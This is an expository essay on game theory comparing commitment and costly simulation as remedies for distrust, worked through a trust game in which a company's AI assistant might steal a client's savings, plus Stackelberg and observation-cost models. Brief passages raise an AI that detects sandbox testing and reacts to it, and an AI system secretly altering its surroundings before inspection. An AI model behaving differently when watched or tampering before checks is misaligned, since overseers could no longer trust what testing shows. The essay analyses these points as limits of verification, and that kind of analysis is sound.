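# Simulation and commitment as ways to make strategic behaviour predictable: what each costs and when each is useful

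## What simulation and commitment are, and what each one costs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what other people choose. One problem it studies is trust. A lender hands over money before the borrower repays it, and a customer often pays a deposit before the builder turns up. Both sides can gain from such a deal. But once the borrower has the money, he may gain still more by keeping it. A lender who foresees this will not lend, so the borrower loses too. He would do better if the lender could predict, with good reason, that he would repay.

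Commitment and simulation can both make strategic behaviour more predictable. Commitment means binding oneself to an action or a rule, so that departing from it becomes impossible or costly. Simulation means learning, at a cost, what another player will do before choosing one's own action. Economists have analysed commitment at least since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg wrote about markets in which one firm moves first. The theory of costly simulation is much newer and owes a good deal to software, because a player may be able to run a copy of another player's program to see what it will do, which is impossible with a person. Both remedies have costs, and it is not obvious whether a player who has one still benefits much from the other.

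### A deal that both sides want and neither gets

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, illustrate the problem with a story about savings. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company, here called Bob, offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bob deals honestly, the arrangement earns a profit of $50,000, which the two share equally. But Bob could instead instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. The strategic choice is Bob's rather than the assistant's, since the assistant only carries out his instructions.

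Alice can trust Bob or walk out, and Bob can cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is the base game, meaning the interaction before anyone can simulate or commit. A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff given what the other player does. If Bob cooperates, Alice's best response is to trust him, since she gets 25 instead of 0. If he defects, her best response is to walk out, since she gets 0 instead of −100. If Alice trusts Bob, he gets 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating. If she walks out, he gets nothing either way.

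A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only pair of actions that qualifies here is Alice walking out when Bob would have defected. Alice would lose 100 by trusting him, and Bob cannot change his payoff at all. In each of the other three pairs, one player would gain by switching. If Alice trusts Bob and he cooperates, he would gain 125 by defecting. If she trusts him and he defects, she would save 100 by walking out. If she walks out when he would have cooperated, she would gain 25 by trusting him.

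Perhaps some trust could survive if the players were less rigid. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, so suppose that Bob defects with probability *q*. Alice's expected payoff from trusting him is then

25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 25 − 125*q*,

which is positive only when *q* is below one fifth. Her possible loss is four times her possible gain, so it doesn't take much suspicion to put her off. Now suppose that Alice trusts with some probability *p* above zero. Bob earns 25*p* by cooperating and 150*p* by defecting, and the second figure is larger however small *p* may be. He therefore defects for certain, and Alice's best response to that is never to trust him. So no equilibrium contains any trust. What remains is a family of equilibria in which Alice always walks out and Bob would have defected at least one time in five, and every one of them pays both players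 zero.

If Alice trusts Bob and he cooperates, each gets 25. Moving there from zero would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes some player better off and none worse off, and it would be a strict one because both players gain. The two payoffs sum to 50 whether Bob cooperates or robs her, so theft in this game moves money around without destroying any. The 50 is lost only when Alice stays away because she fears theft.

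Bob may well have instructed his assistant long before Alice decides, but this doesn't help him if she can't see the instruction. Telling her about it doesn't help either, because he would say the same thing if he planned to rob her.

### Bob binds himself, or Alice looks

Bob could make his promise to cooperate credible by, for example, signing a contract with a penalty larger than the 125 he would gain by cheating. Alice can then work out that cooperating is better for him, so she trusts him. Game theorists call a player in Bob's position a Stackelberg leader, meaning that he commits first and the other player observes his commitment before choosing her best response.

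The alternative, simulation, leaves Bob unbound and lets Alice find out what he has done. In the story of Kovařík and colleagues, the company shares part of the assistant's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. She then learns whether the assistant will cooperate or defect, and she hands over her savings only if it will cooperate. Alice is the simulator and Bob is the simulated player. The arrangement works only if the assistant doesn't learn that it has been simulated or can't react to that knowledge.

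Kovařík and colleagues compare simulation to a commitment that Alice extracts from Bob for a fee, but they point out two differences from the Stackelberg case. The observer pays, rather than the player whose action becomes fixed. The observed player also doesn't know whether he is being simulated, because the observer decides. If Alice might save her $7,000 and trust Bob without simulating him, he has some reason to defect now and then.

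*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) distinguishes two kinds of cost that arise when a principal engages an agent to act on her behalf, as shareholders do with the manager of their company. The principal incurs monitoring costs to keep the agent in line, and the agent may incur bonding costs to guarantee that he will not harm her. Simulation is a form of monitoring, and commitment by the trusted party is bonding. Monitoring in the paper's sense also includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules.

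The division is less clean in practice. Jensen and Meckling wanted their theory to explain why managers themselves hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts, in which case the person being inspected pays the inspector. Bob does something similar when he releases his code, without which Alice could not simulate him. He does so because he forgoes 25 every time she walks out, as the table shows.

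Commitment and simulation also differ in what Alice has to believe. A commitment works only if she believes it will hold, and there are many ways it could fail to hold. *Conditional Recall* (2025) surveys commitment devices and notes that legal contracts leave things out and cost money to enforce, and that reputation works only with patient players and accurate monitoring. The two remedies are therefore hard to separate neatly, because reputation, a common form of commitment, already relies on somebody watching.

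With simulation, Alice doesn't have to take Bob's word, but she still has to believe that the program she tested is the one she will deal with. Bob might give her fake source code, or change the real code after she has seen it. Kovařík and colleagues list both among the limits of their approach. If Alice hopes that the prospect of a check will keep Bob honest, Bob also has to believe that she really will check. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. In one of its variants, a principal who hires an agent commits to a schedule of payments but not to a rate of inspection. She can still announce how often she will inspect a given kind of result, but the agent has reason to believe her only if that rate is part of an equilibrium, so that she has no reason to change it later.

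Finally, commitment and simulation require Alice to see different things. With commitment, she must see whatever binds Bob, because a bond she doesn't know about won't change what she does. She doesn't need to see the action itself, since she can infer it. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (Li, 2026) has a stronger result. In its model of contracting, principals whose greater ability to keep promises stays hidden earn no more than the least reliable principal would earn if everyone knew she was the least reliable. With simulation, Alice must see the action or the program that will produce it, but her decision to look can stay hidden from Bob. Being open to simulation can harm Bob in ways the payoff table leaves out. For example, a company that reveals its code may give away trade secrets as well as its intentions.

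### Price, temptation and loss

It is easy to confuse three different amounts of money when asking what these tools cost.

One cost is the price of the tool. For simulation, this is the simulation cost, *c*, which Alice pays for a single simulation. In the story, it is 7. For commitment, it is the binding cost, *k*, which a player pays to get a commitment of the strength needed. A lawyer's fee is an example of a binding cost.

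A commitment must also withstand temptation, which for Bob is the 125 he would gain by cheating a trusting Alice. A player's commitment power is the largest temptation, in payoff units, that their commitment can withstand. The size of the temptation can be very different from the cost of the commitment. If Bob signs a contract with a penalty of 130 and then cooperates, he never pays the penalty, and the contract may have cost him very little to draw up. Bob needs a commitment that can withstand a temptation of 125, but he would pay at most 25 for it, because that is all Alice's trust is worth to him if he keeps his word.

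The last is the payoff that the players lose in equilibrium compared with honest dealing. Jensen and Meckling call this the "residual loss" and add it to the principal's monitoring costs and the agent's bonding costs. They define it as the value of whatever divergence from the principal's interest remains after all the monitoring and bonding that was worth doing. Alice and Bob have neither tool in the base game, so the 25 that each of them loses is all residual loss.

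An example from Li shows how too little commitment power lowers payoffs even when nobody breaks a promise. A borrower offers an interest rate *r*, and an investor decides how much to lend. The project returns twice the sum invested. The borrower then either repays the loan with interest or defaults, in which case a court gives her endowment to the investor. She will repay only if the endowment is worth at least as much as the repayment, so the endowment measures her commitment power. Given his costs in the model, an investor who expects repayment lends an amount equal to *r*. The borrower's gain is therefore 2*r* − *r*(1 + *r*) = *r* − *r*², which is largest at *r* = 1/2. She owes 3/4 at that rate, so she can credibly offer it if her endowment is known to be worth at least 3/4, and she then earns 1/4.

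If her endowment is only 5/16, the highest rate she can credibly offer falls to 1/4, because at that rate she owes exactly 5/16. The investor lends half as much as before, and her gain drops to 3/16. In both cases she repays in full and the court never takes any of her endowment. Her gain is 1/16 smaller because she can't credibly promise to repay the larger loan.

Simulation can also cost Alice more than its fee. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when a simulation costs 7, the equilibrium in which Alice uses it leaves her with 16.25, which is 8.75 less than she would get from an honest Bob. This loss is larger than the fee for one simulation, even though she does not simulate every time.

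### When two tools are substitutes, and when they are complements

Two tools are substitutes if having one lowers the added value of the other, and complements if having one raises it. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give a precise form of the second idea, which they trace to the economist Francis Edgeworth. For two tools it comes down to comparing four outcomes. Write V(neither), V(simulation), V(commitment) and V(both) for the payoff with neither tool, with each alone and with both together. The tools are complements if

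V(both) − V(commitment) > V(simulation) − V(neither),

which means that simulation adds more for somebody who can already commit than for somebody who cannot. If the left side is smaller, they are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, neither tool affects the value of the other. (The original definition also counts this borderline case as complementary.) Moving terms across the inequality shows that if commitment raises the value of simulation, simulation must raise the value of commitment by the same amount. There is no such thing as a one-way complement.

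In price theory's more familiar test, two goods are complements if a rise in the price of one reduces the use of the other. That test suits flour and yeast, but it is a poor guide here because how often people use a tool does not always reflect how much it is worth to them. In the trust game, Alice simulates at the same rate over a wide range of simulation costs.

Suppose two experts each see a different toss of a fair coin, and the task is to estimate whether the tosses differ. One toss alone doesn't help, but the two together give the answer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), a paper on combining expert opinions, puts the value at 0 with neither signal, 0 with either one alone and 1/4 with both. The signals are complements because each is worth more once the other is known. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives an example of substitutes, in which each of two signals is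 worth slightly more than one point alone and the two together are worth exactly the same, so someone who has one gains nothing from the other. Each signal has two parts. The first fully answers one question, and the second helps with another question only when combined with the other signal's second part. If the larger reward goes to the second question instead, the same two signals become complements.

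So whether simulation and commitment belong to one class or the other depends on the game, on whose payoff V measures, and on whether V is net of *c* and *k*. Alice's four values, Bob's four values and their sums may each follow a different pattern. V must be net of *c* and *k* to measure what the tools are worth to the players who bear those costs. Some of the values may be negative. Milgrom and Roberts, with Japanese manufacturing in mind, argued that a firm that copies a single practice from a successful system can end up worse off than if it had copied nothing, even if copying the full set would have been profitable. For the trust game, only V(neither) is settled so far, at zero for each player.

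## Theory: how strong a commitment must be, and why it must be observed

Alice walks out because she can't rely on Bob to take 25 when he could take 150. A commitment changes this only if it outweighs the temptation and Alice knows about it. The required strength is easy to calculate, but economists have argued since the 1990s about how well Alice has to know about the commitment.

### What a player gains by committing first

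In Stackelberg's model, two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. If one firm, the leader, can fix a large output first and its rival sees this, the rival does best to make less, and the leader earns more than if both had chosen at the same time. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that the commitment must be absolute, so that the leader can't back out. He illustrates the leader's advantage with a small game, in which the leader's payoff is listed first.

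| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. Without commitment, he therefore plays Up, the follower answers with Left, and each gets 1. If he commits to Down, she does better with Right, and he gets 2. He gains by committing to an action he would never otherwise choose, because the commitment changes her reply.

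This is a pure commitment, which fixes a single action. A mixed commitment fixes only the probabilities of the actions. Suppose the leader commits to playing Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. The follower expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so she still plays Right, and he earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. By lowering the probability of Down towards one half, he can get as close as he likes to 2.5. If he instead tossed a coin first and then committed to the result, the follower would see the result, and he could never average more than 2.

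Alice gains much less if Bob can commit to a mixed strategy. If he binds himself to cooperate, each of them gets 25. If he can bind himself to cooperate just over 80% of the time, her expected payoff from trusting him is just above zero, so she still trusts him. His own expected payoff is then close to 25 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.2 = 50, the whole gain from the deal. The mixed promise is no easier to keep, because he still gives up 125 each time the draw requires him to cooperate. A single theft also doesn't prove that he broke his word.

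*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. Committing to a pure strategy offers no such guarantee, since a rock-paper-scissors player who commits to rock loses every time.

Which kind of commitment makes sense depends on what the follower can see. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, note that randomising doesn't help a leader if the follower sees his actual choice before she moves. It can help if she knows how often he has taken each action in the long run but not what he is doing today. Security patrols are the usual example. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) justifies mixed commitment on the grounds that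 an attacker can watch the guards repeatedly and learn how often they visit each place. A company with thousands of customers could likewise have a known record of honest dealing, though a Bob who deals only once would have no such record.

### How strong Bob's promise must be

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) extended the idea of commitment from markets to bargaining and military conflict. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit him with the idea that a commitment brings an advantage only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. Bob could try any of the devices Schelling discussed, which include contracts, forfeits, delegation and reputation.

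If a contract penalises theft, the penalty must at least match Bob's temptation of 150 − 25 = 125. At exactly 125 he is indifferent, and any higher penalty makes honesty strictly better for him. A penalty of 100 would change nothing, because Bob would still keep 50 after paying it, more than the 25 he gets by being honest, and Alice would still walk out. If a court catches only half of all thefts, the penalty must be 250 to have the same effect. That is more than the 150 Bob could steal, so he would need other assets to pay it.

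Who receives the money also matters. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study leaders who commit to pay other players if a certain outcome occurs. If Bob's forfeit goes to Alice rather than to a court, 101 is enough to make her trust him. He steals, pays her 101 and keeps 49, and she ends up with 1 instead of the 0 she gets by walking out. At 125, they each end up with 25 whether he steals or not. So a smaller forfeit can win Alice's trust if it is paid to her than if it is a fine, though Bob gets more than half of the gain if the forfeit is between 100 and 125.

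Delegation means handing the decision to somebody with different incentives. Bob could place the savings with a custodian bank that has nothing to gain from the theft. Alice then has to know that he can't overrule the bank.

With reputation, the penalty is lost business. Suppose that Bob could make the same deal every year, that one theft would end all later deals, and that he values each year's income at a fraction δ of the previous year's. His future honest income is then worth 25δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 125 when δ is 5/6. If δ is lower, he needs another bond as well. When δ is 3/4, for example, the later deals are worth 75, and a contract with a penalty of 50 makes up the difference. Two bonds that are each too weak alone can therefore be strong enough together, and may cost less than one very strong contract.

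Commitment power is therefore a matter of degree, and a player can often get more of it at a cost. A simple model adds a stage before the trust game, in which Bob announces an action and a penalty no larger than his commitment power. The two then play as before, except that Bob loses the penalty from his payoff if he departs from the announced action. The lowest commitment power at which honest dealing is an equilibrium is 125 in this game. A cost function gives the cost of each level of commitment power, and the binding cost, *k*, is the cost of that lowest level.

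This cost function tends to rise in steps. Suppose Bob's word costs him nothing and holds for stakes of up to $5. For $100, a lawyer will draw up a contract that holds for stakes of up to $100,000, because above that sum Bob would rather leave the country for good. He has no stronger commitment to offer, so beyond that the cost is infinite. Bob's temptation in the full deal is $125,000, so he can't buy a strong enough commitment, even though one four fifths as strong costs only $100. If the deal can shrink in proportion, Alice can entrust him with $80,000. His temptation is then exactly $100,000, and each of them earns $20,000 before the lawyer's fee. Li's borrower was in much the same position and had to settle for a smaller loan.

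### A follower who may misread the leader

So far Alice has known exactly what Bob committed to. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked how much of the leader's advantage remains if the follower sees the leader's choice imperfectly. His example simplifies Stackelberg's market. The leader can choose S, the large output of a Stackelberg leader, or C, the output he would choose if both firms moved at once. The follower also chooses S or C, but her S is the small output that best responds to the leader's S, and her C is the output she would choose if both firms moved at once. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, again with the leader's first.

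| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two move at once, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so he plays C. Her best response is also C, and each gets 4. If she can see his choice, he plays S, she answers with S, and he gets 5. In this game commitment lowers the follower's payoff by 2 and raises the leader's by only 1, whereas Bob's pure commitment helps both players. Observation plays the same role in both games.

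Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is correct 99 times in 100. The only equilibrium in pure strategies has the leader playing C and the follower ignoring her signal and playing C too, just as if they had moved simultaneously. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. The follower would know he was playing S, because in equilibrium her beliefs about his strategy are correct, so she would treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But if she plays S whatever she sees, the leader can switch to C and get 6. By the same argument, any chance of error, however small, removes the leader's whole advantage.

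This is an odd result, since it makes an almost perfect signal worth no more than none. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that it depends on leaving out mixed strategies. The game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small, and for Bagwell's payoffs it is easy to find. Let *ε* be the chance that the signal is wrong, and let the leader play C with probability *x*. The follower gains 1 by playing S rather than C if the leader chose S, and loses 1 if he chose C. On seeing the signal for C, she is indifferent when the two cases are equally likely:

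(1 − *x*)*ε* = *x*(1 − *ε*), which gives *x* = *ε*.

So the leader plays C exactly as often as the signal errs. The follower plays S when the signal shows S. When it shows C, she plays S with probability (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*), which leaves the leader indifferent between his two actions. With 1% noise, he plays S 99% of the time, she plays S in 49% of the cases where the signal shows C, and he earns about 4.99. She has a reason to respond to the signal only because he occasionally plays C.

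There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and earns about 4.01. Turocy computed all three and found that the high-commitment equilibrium lasts until the signal is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to games with many players. They found that when a little noise is added, the game has equilibrium outcomes close to at least one outcome of the game without noise, but only if the payoffs contain no special coincidences.

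Of the three equilibria, Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome, and Huck and Müller's experienced laboratory players also ended up near it. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, were less confident that play would end there. They examined processes in which strategies with higher payoffs spread, and most of these could settle on C, often as the only long-run outcome. Part of the reason is that each player strictly loses by deviating from the pure equilibrium, whereas in a mixed one the leader gains nothing by keeping to the right probabilities.

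The leader's advantage is safer if he sometimes makes mistakes. Oechssler and Schlag cite a result by Adolph to this effect, and Bagwell's example shows why it holds. Suppose the leader takes the action he didn't intend with probability *τ*. If the follower sees the signal for C when she expected S, either the leader made a mistake or the signal was wrong. A mistake is the more likely explanation whenever *τ* is greater than *ε*, and she then does best to believe the signal. Once she follows her signal, intending S is better for the leader as long as the signal is right more than three quarters of the time. The leader doesn't need to randomise deliberately. In Bagwell's argument, he lost his advantage because the signal was noisy and the follower was certain what he would do.

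### A follower who must pay to look

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, replaced the noise with an observation cost. The follower learns the leader's action exactly if she pays a small cost, *e*, and otherwise learns nothing. This is closer to Alice's situation, and the follower's certainty undermines commitment here too. If she is sure that the leader has played S, she has no reason to pay, and if she never looks, he is better off playing C. According to the summary of the 2004 theorem in Morgan and Várdy (2005), *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, the value of commitment disappears completely in pure equilibria, but mixed strategies restore it if the observation cost is small enough.

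With Bagwell's payoffs, suppose the leader plays C with probability *x*. A follower who plays S without looking expects 2(1 − *x*) + 3*x* = 2 + *x*. If she looks and plays her best reply, she expects 2(1 − *x*) + 4*x* − *e* = 2 + 2*x* − *e*. She is indifferent when *x* = *e*. The leader gets 5 from S whether she looks or not. From C he gets 4 if she looks and 6 if she doesn't, which averages 5 when she looks half the time. So there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays C with probability *e*, the follower looks half the time, and the leader earns the full 5. This equilibrium holds as long as *e* is at most 1/2. Above that, a follower who doesn't look would rather play C.

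In this equilibrium, a higher cost of looking makes the leader depart from S more often but doesn't change how often the follower looks. The follower earns 2 + *e*, so she is better off when looking costs more, because the leader's departures give her 3 or 4 instead of 2. This agrees with Várdy's theorem, including the condition that *e* be small. But the equilibrium without commitment still exists, so the leader can't count on getting 5.

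In some games even the mixed equilibrium disappears. Morgan and Várdy (2005) analyse contests, in which two rivals spend money to win a prize and spending more improves a rival's chance. Suppose winning is worth 150 to a lobbying group and 100 to its opponent, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If they spend at the same time, the group spends 36, the opponent spends 24, and the group's expected gain is 54. If the group spends first and the opponent sees how much, the group does best to spend 56.25. The opponent then cuts its spending to 18.75, and the group's expected gain rises to 56.25. But if the opponent has to pay any amount, however small, to see the group's spending, the group's expected gain falls back to 54.

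Mixing can't help because the lobbying group has a single best level of spending, whatever the chance that its opponent is looking. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, the leader can be indifferent between S and C, so he is willing to randomise. The lobbying group's opponent can work out the best level without looking, so it has no reason to look. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that many standard models of competition share this weakness, including Stackelberg's own model and models of price competition. In these models, a small cost of looking gives everyone the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were invisible.

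Commitment keeps its value in what Morgan and Várdy call a tournament, where the second player can pay to see the result of the first player's effort rather than the effort itself. A long jumper who knows how hard her rival trained still doesn't know how far he jumped, because luck plays a part. She therefore has a reason to look even when she can predict his effort, and if looking is cheap enough, the first player keeps the whole advantage of committing.

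Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, doubt that the fragility results tell us much about real situations. Those results all assume a follower who is completely certain what the leader will do. Real people are rarely that sure of one another's preferences or rationality, so they would go to some trouble to observe the leader's action, which gives the leader a reason to commit. Morgan and Várdy's own results partly support this objection. When they replaced perfectly rational players with players who make mistakes, commitment regained its value.

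Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also show how often a follower must observe the leader. In their example, which has somewhat different payoffs, she sees his action with probability *p*, and he doesn't know whether she saw it. The leader gets 7 if he keeps to his commitment. If he departs from it, he gets 6 when she sees his action and 10 when she doesn't. He therefore keeps to it if 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*) is no more than 7, so *p* must be at least three quarters. The same calculation with Bagwell's payoffs gives one half, which is why Várdy's follower looks half the time, just often enough to remove the leader's incentive to depart from his commitment.

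The value of commitment also depends on how the follower can buy information. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the second player in a contest pay for a more or less precise signal, instead of choosing between a perfect view and none. A mixed equilibrium then exists that fully preserves the value of commitment, and the first player earns more than in the ordinary contest with free observation.

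Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer seem right to object that Bagwell's result doesn't make commitment useless whenever observation is imperfect. But their argument rescues the leader's advantage by giving the follower a reason to look, and looking still costs her something. Bob can't solve the problem just by signing a contract with a large enough penalty if Alice has to pay to confirm that he signed it. If she were so sure of him that she never checked, he could skip the contract, save the lawyer's fee and rob her. The comparison should therefore include the cost of making a commitment visible as well as *k*, and that cost may fall on Alice rather than Bob.

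### Honesty that others can detect only at a cost

Some of the strongest commitments involve no contract. A person who would feel terrible after cheating has a reason to stay honest even when no court would find out. In 1987 the economist Robert Frank modelled such honest dispositions as a commitment device. Having a conscience is an advantage if other people can recognise it, because honest people can then choose one another as partners. But recognising it takes effort, and dishonest people have a strong incentive to imitate its outward signs.

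In a small example, two honest partners earn 4 each, two cheats earn 2 each, and a cheat with an honest partner earns 6 while the partner earns nothing. An honest person can give up 1 to check who is honest and choose an honest partner, which leaves 4 − 1 = 3. If a share *h* of the population is honest, honest people who don't check earn 4*h* on average, so checking is worthwhile only when *h* is below three quarters.

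When less than three quarters of the population is honest, honest people check and earn 3, while cheats are left with one another and earn 2. If the more successful disposition spreads, honesty grows. Above three quarters, nobody checks, cheats earn more than honest people, and honesty declines. The population therefore settles with one person in four dishonest. If checking costs 0.2 instead of 1, the dishonest share falls to one in twenty. If it costs more than 2, honest people earn less than cheats even when they check, and honesty dies out. As with Várdy's leader, the amount of cheating depends on the cost of checking and doesn't fall to zero while checking costs anything.

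A conscience strong enough to withstand a temptation of 125 is still worth nothing to Bob if Alice can't recognise it. The same is true of any commitment inside the player, including one written into a program. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines the ability to commit as the ability to make others' model of one's future behaviour match one's own. It also warns that checking can take a lot of resources. Even if an AI system rebuilt itself so that others could read it easily, they would have to make sure that it hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. A more powerful system could do this checking for the others, but running it might use more resources than the extra cooperation is worth.

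If Bob's bond is public and easy to read, like a deposit held by a court, Alice doesn't need another way to predict his behaviour. Otherwise, she needs some way to find out what he will do, and she will use it only if the benefit justifies the payoff she gives up. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, describe simulation in these terms, as a Stackelberg game in which the follower must give up some payoff before she can see the leader's mixed commitment.

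## Theory: paying to learn exactly what the other player will do

Suppose Bob has made no commitment, but Alice can pay to learn what he has instructed his assistant to do. Kovařík and colleagues built a general model of this situation, which they call a simulation game. They take any two-player base game and give one player an extra action, which is to pay *c*, learn the other player's action and then play a best response to it. This is pure-strategy simulation, because it reveals the exact action, even if the other player chose it by tossing a coin.

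### Solving the trust game

The extra action adds a row to the trust game. Alice pays *c* whether or not she goes on to trust Bob.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always cooperate and she could save the fee by trusting him blindly. She can't trust blindly every time either, because he would then always defect. In any equilibrium that involves trust, both players must randomise in a way that leaves the other indifferent between two actions.

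Let Bob defect with probability *q*. Compared with trusting blindly, simulating saves Alice 100 whenever he defects and costs her *c* every time. She is indifferent when 100*q* = *c*, so

*q* = *c*/100.

Now let Alice simulate with probability *s* and otherwise trust blindly. Bob gets 25 by cooperating, whichever she does. By defecting he gets 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, which averages 150(1 − *s*). The two are equal when *s* = 5/6. Alice's payoff follows from putting *q* = *c*/100 into her payoff from blind trust, 25 − 125*q*, which gives

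25 − 1.25*c*.

With the programmer's fee of 7, Bob defects 7% of the time, Alice earns 16.25 and Bob earns 25. Over 1,200 such deals, Alice would on average simulate Bob 1,000 times and trust him blindly 200 times. Bob would be honest in 1,116 deals and defect in 84. Alice would catch him in 70 of those 84, and he would rob her in the other 14.

Alice's payoff falls by 1.25 for each increase of 1 in the simulation cost *c*, even though she pays it in only five deals out of six. The rest of her loss comes from Bob defecting more often when simulation is more expensive. Bob loses nothing as *c* rises. At *c* = 20, he defects one time in five and Alice's payoff reaches zero. If *c* is higher than 20, she would rather walk out than simulate or trust him blindly, so this simulation equilibrium disappears.

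The old equilibrium, in which Alice always walks out, remains at every positive simulation cost. If she is certain that Bob will defect, she has no reason to pay for a simulation, and if she never deals with him, he gains nothing by becoming honest. Bob doesn't have to defect every time. If he defects with probability *q*, Alice still walks out without simulating as long as her expected gain from discovering an honest Bob, 25(1 − *q*), is no more than the cost *c*. At a cost of 7, that means he defects at least 72% of the time.

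| Simulation cost | What Alice does | How often Bob defects | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | always simulates | never | 25 − *c*, 25 |
| Between 0 and 20 | simulates 5/6 of the time, otherwise trusts blindly | *c*/100 | 25 − 1.25*c*, 25 |
| Between 0 and 20 | always walks out | at least 1 − *c*/25 | 0, 0 |
| Above 20 | always walks out | at least 1/5 | 0, 0 |

Cheap simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who have come to expect the worst of each other can keep earning nothing even when a simulation costs a few dollars.

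### Why the cost changes Bob's behaviour and not Alice's

Kovařík and colleagues explain much of this with the value of information, which is how much the simulator would gain, before subtracting the fee, from knowing the other player's action in advance. If Bob defects with probability *q* below one fifth, Alice would trust him without simulating, and the information is worth 100*q* because it saves her from theft. If *q* is above one fifth, she would walk out without simulating, and the information is worth 25(1 − *q*) because it lets her find the honest deals. The value is highest when *q* is exactly one fifth, where it is 20, so Alice never simulates if the fee is above 20.

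If the simulator simulates only some of the time, the value of information must equal *c*. If it were higher, she would always simulate, and if it were lower, she never would. When *c* is 7, the two are equal if Bob defects either 7% or 72% of the time. He defects 7% of the time in the simulation equilibrium and at least 72% of the time in the walk-out equilibrium.

Alice's rate of simulation stays at 5/6 whatever the fee, because it has to keep Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bob doesn't pay the fee. Bob's rate of defection has to keep Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting him blindly. Each increase of 1 in the fee lowers her payoff from simulating by 1, so his rate of defection must rise linearly with the fee. Várdy's follower and leader face an equivalent problem and behave in the same way. An observer therefore couldn't tell from how often Alice simulates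 whether it costs her 1 or 19, but might be able to guess from how often she catches Bob defecting.

The same pattern holds in every simulation game, according to Kovařík and colleagues, except at a finite number of costs that they call breakpoints. Between two breakpoints, any equilibrium can continue as the cost changes, with the simulator's strategy staying the same and the simulated player's probabilities changing linearly. At a breakpoint, some equilibria appear or disappear. The trust game has breakpoints at 0 and 20, but larger games can have far more. If Alice and Bob want to meet at one of several cafés and can't agree which, each group of cafés has an equilibrium in which they randomise among that group. Simulation has a different value in nearly every one of these equilibria, so the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of cafés.

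When simulation is cheap, how often Alice simulates in a game like this one depends only on what Bob stands to gain and lose by cheating. He gains 125 if she trusts him blindly and loses 25 if she simulates. She simulates at a rate equal to the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 125/150, or 5/6. If Bob has several ways to cheat, she has to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to loss. Suppose he could also skim a smaller amount, which would leave him with 60 and Alice with −10. Simulating 7/12 of the time would deter skimming alone, but Alice must still simulate 5/6 of the time to deter him from taking everything. At that rate skimming earns him only 10 on average, so when he does cheat, he takes everything.

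A negative cost means that somebody pays Alice to simulate. She then always simulates, because doing so lets her best respond to whatever Bob does and earns her the payment as well. Bob knows this and picks the action that is best for him given that she will see it and respond. That makes him a Stackelberg leader who commits to a pure strategy, so he cooperates, and the walk-out equilibrium disappears. At zero cost that equilibrium still exists, but if there were any chance, however small, that Bob would cooperate by mistake, Alice would do better to simulate than to walk out.

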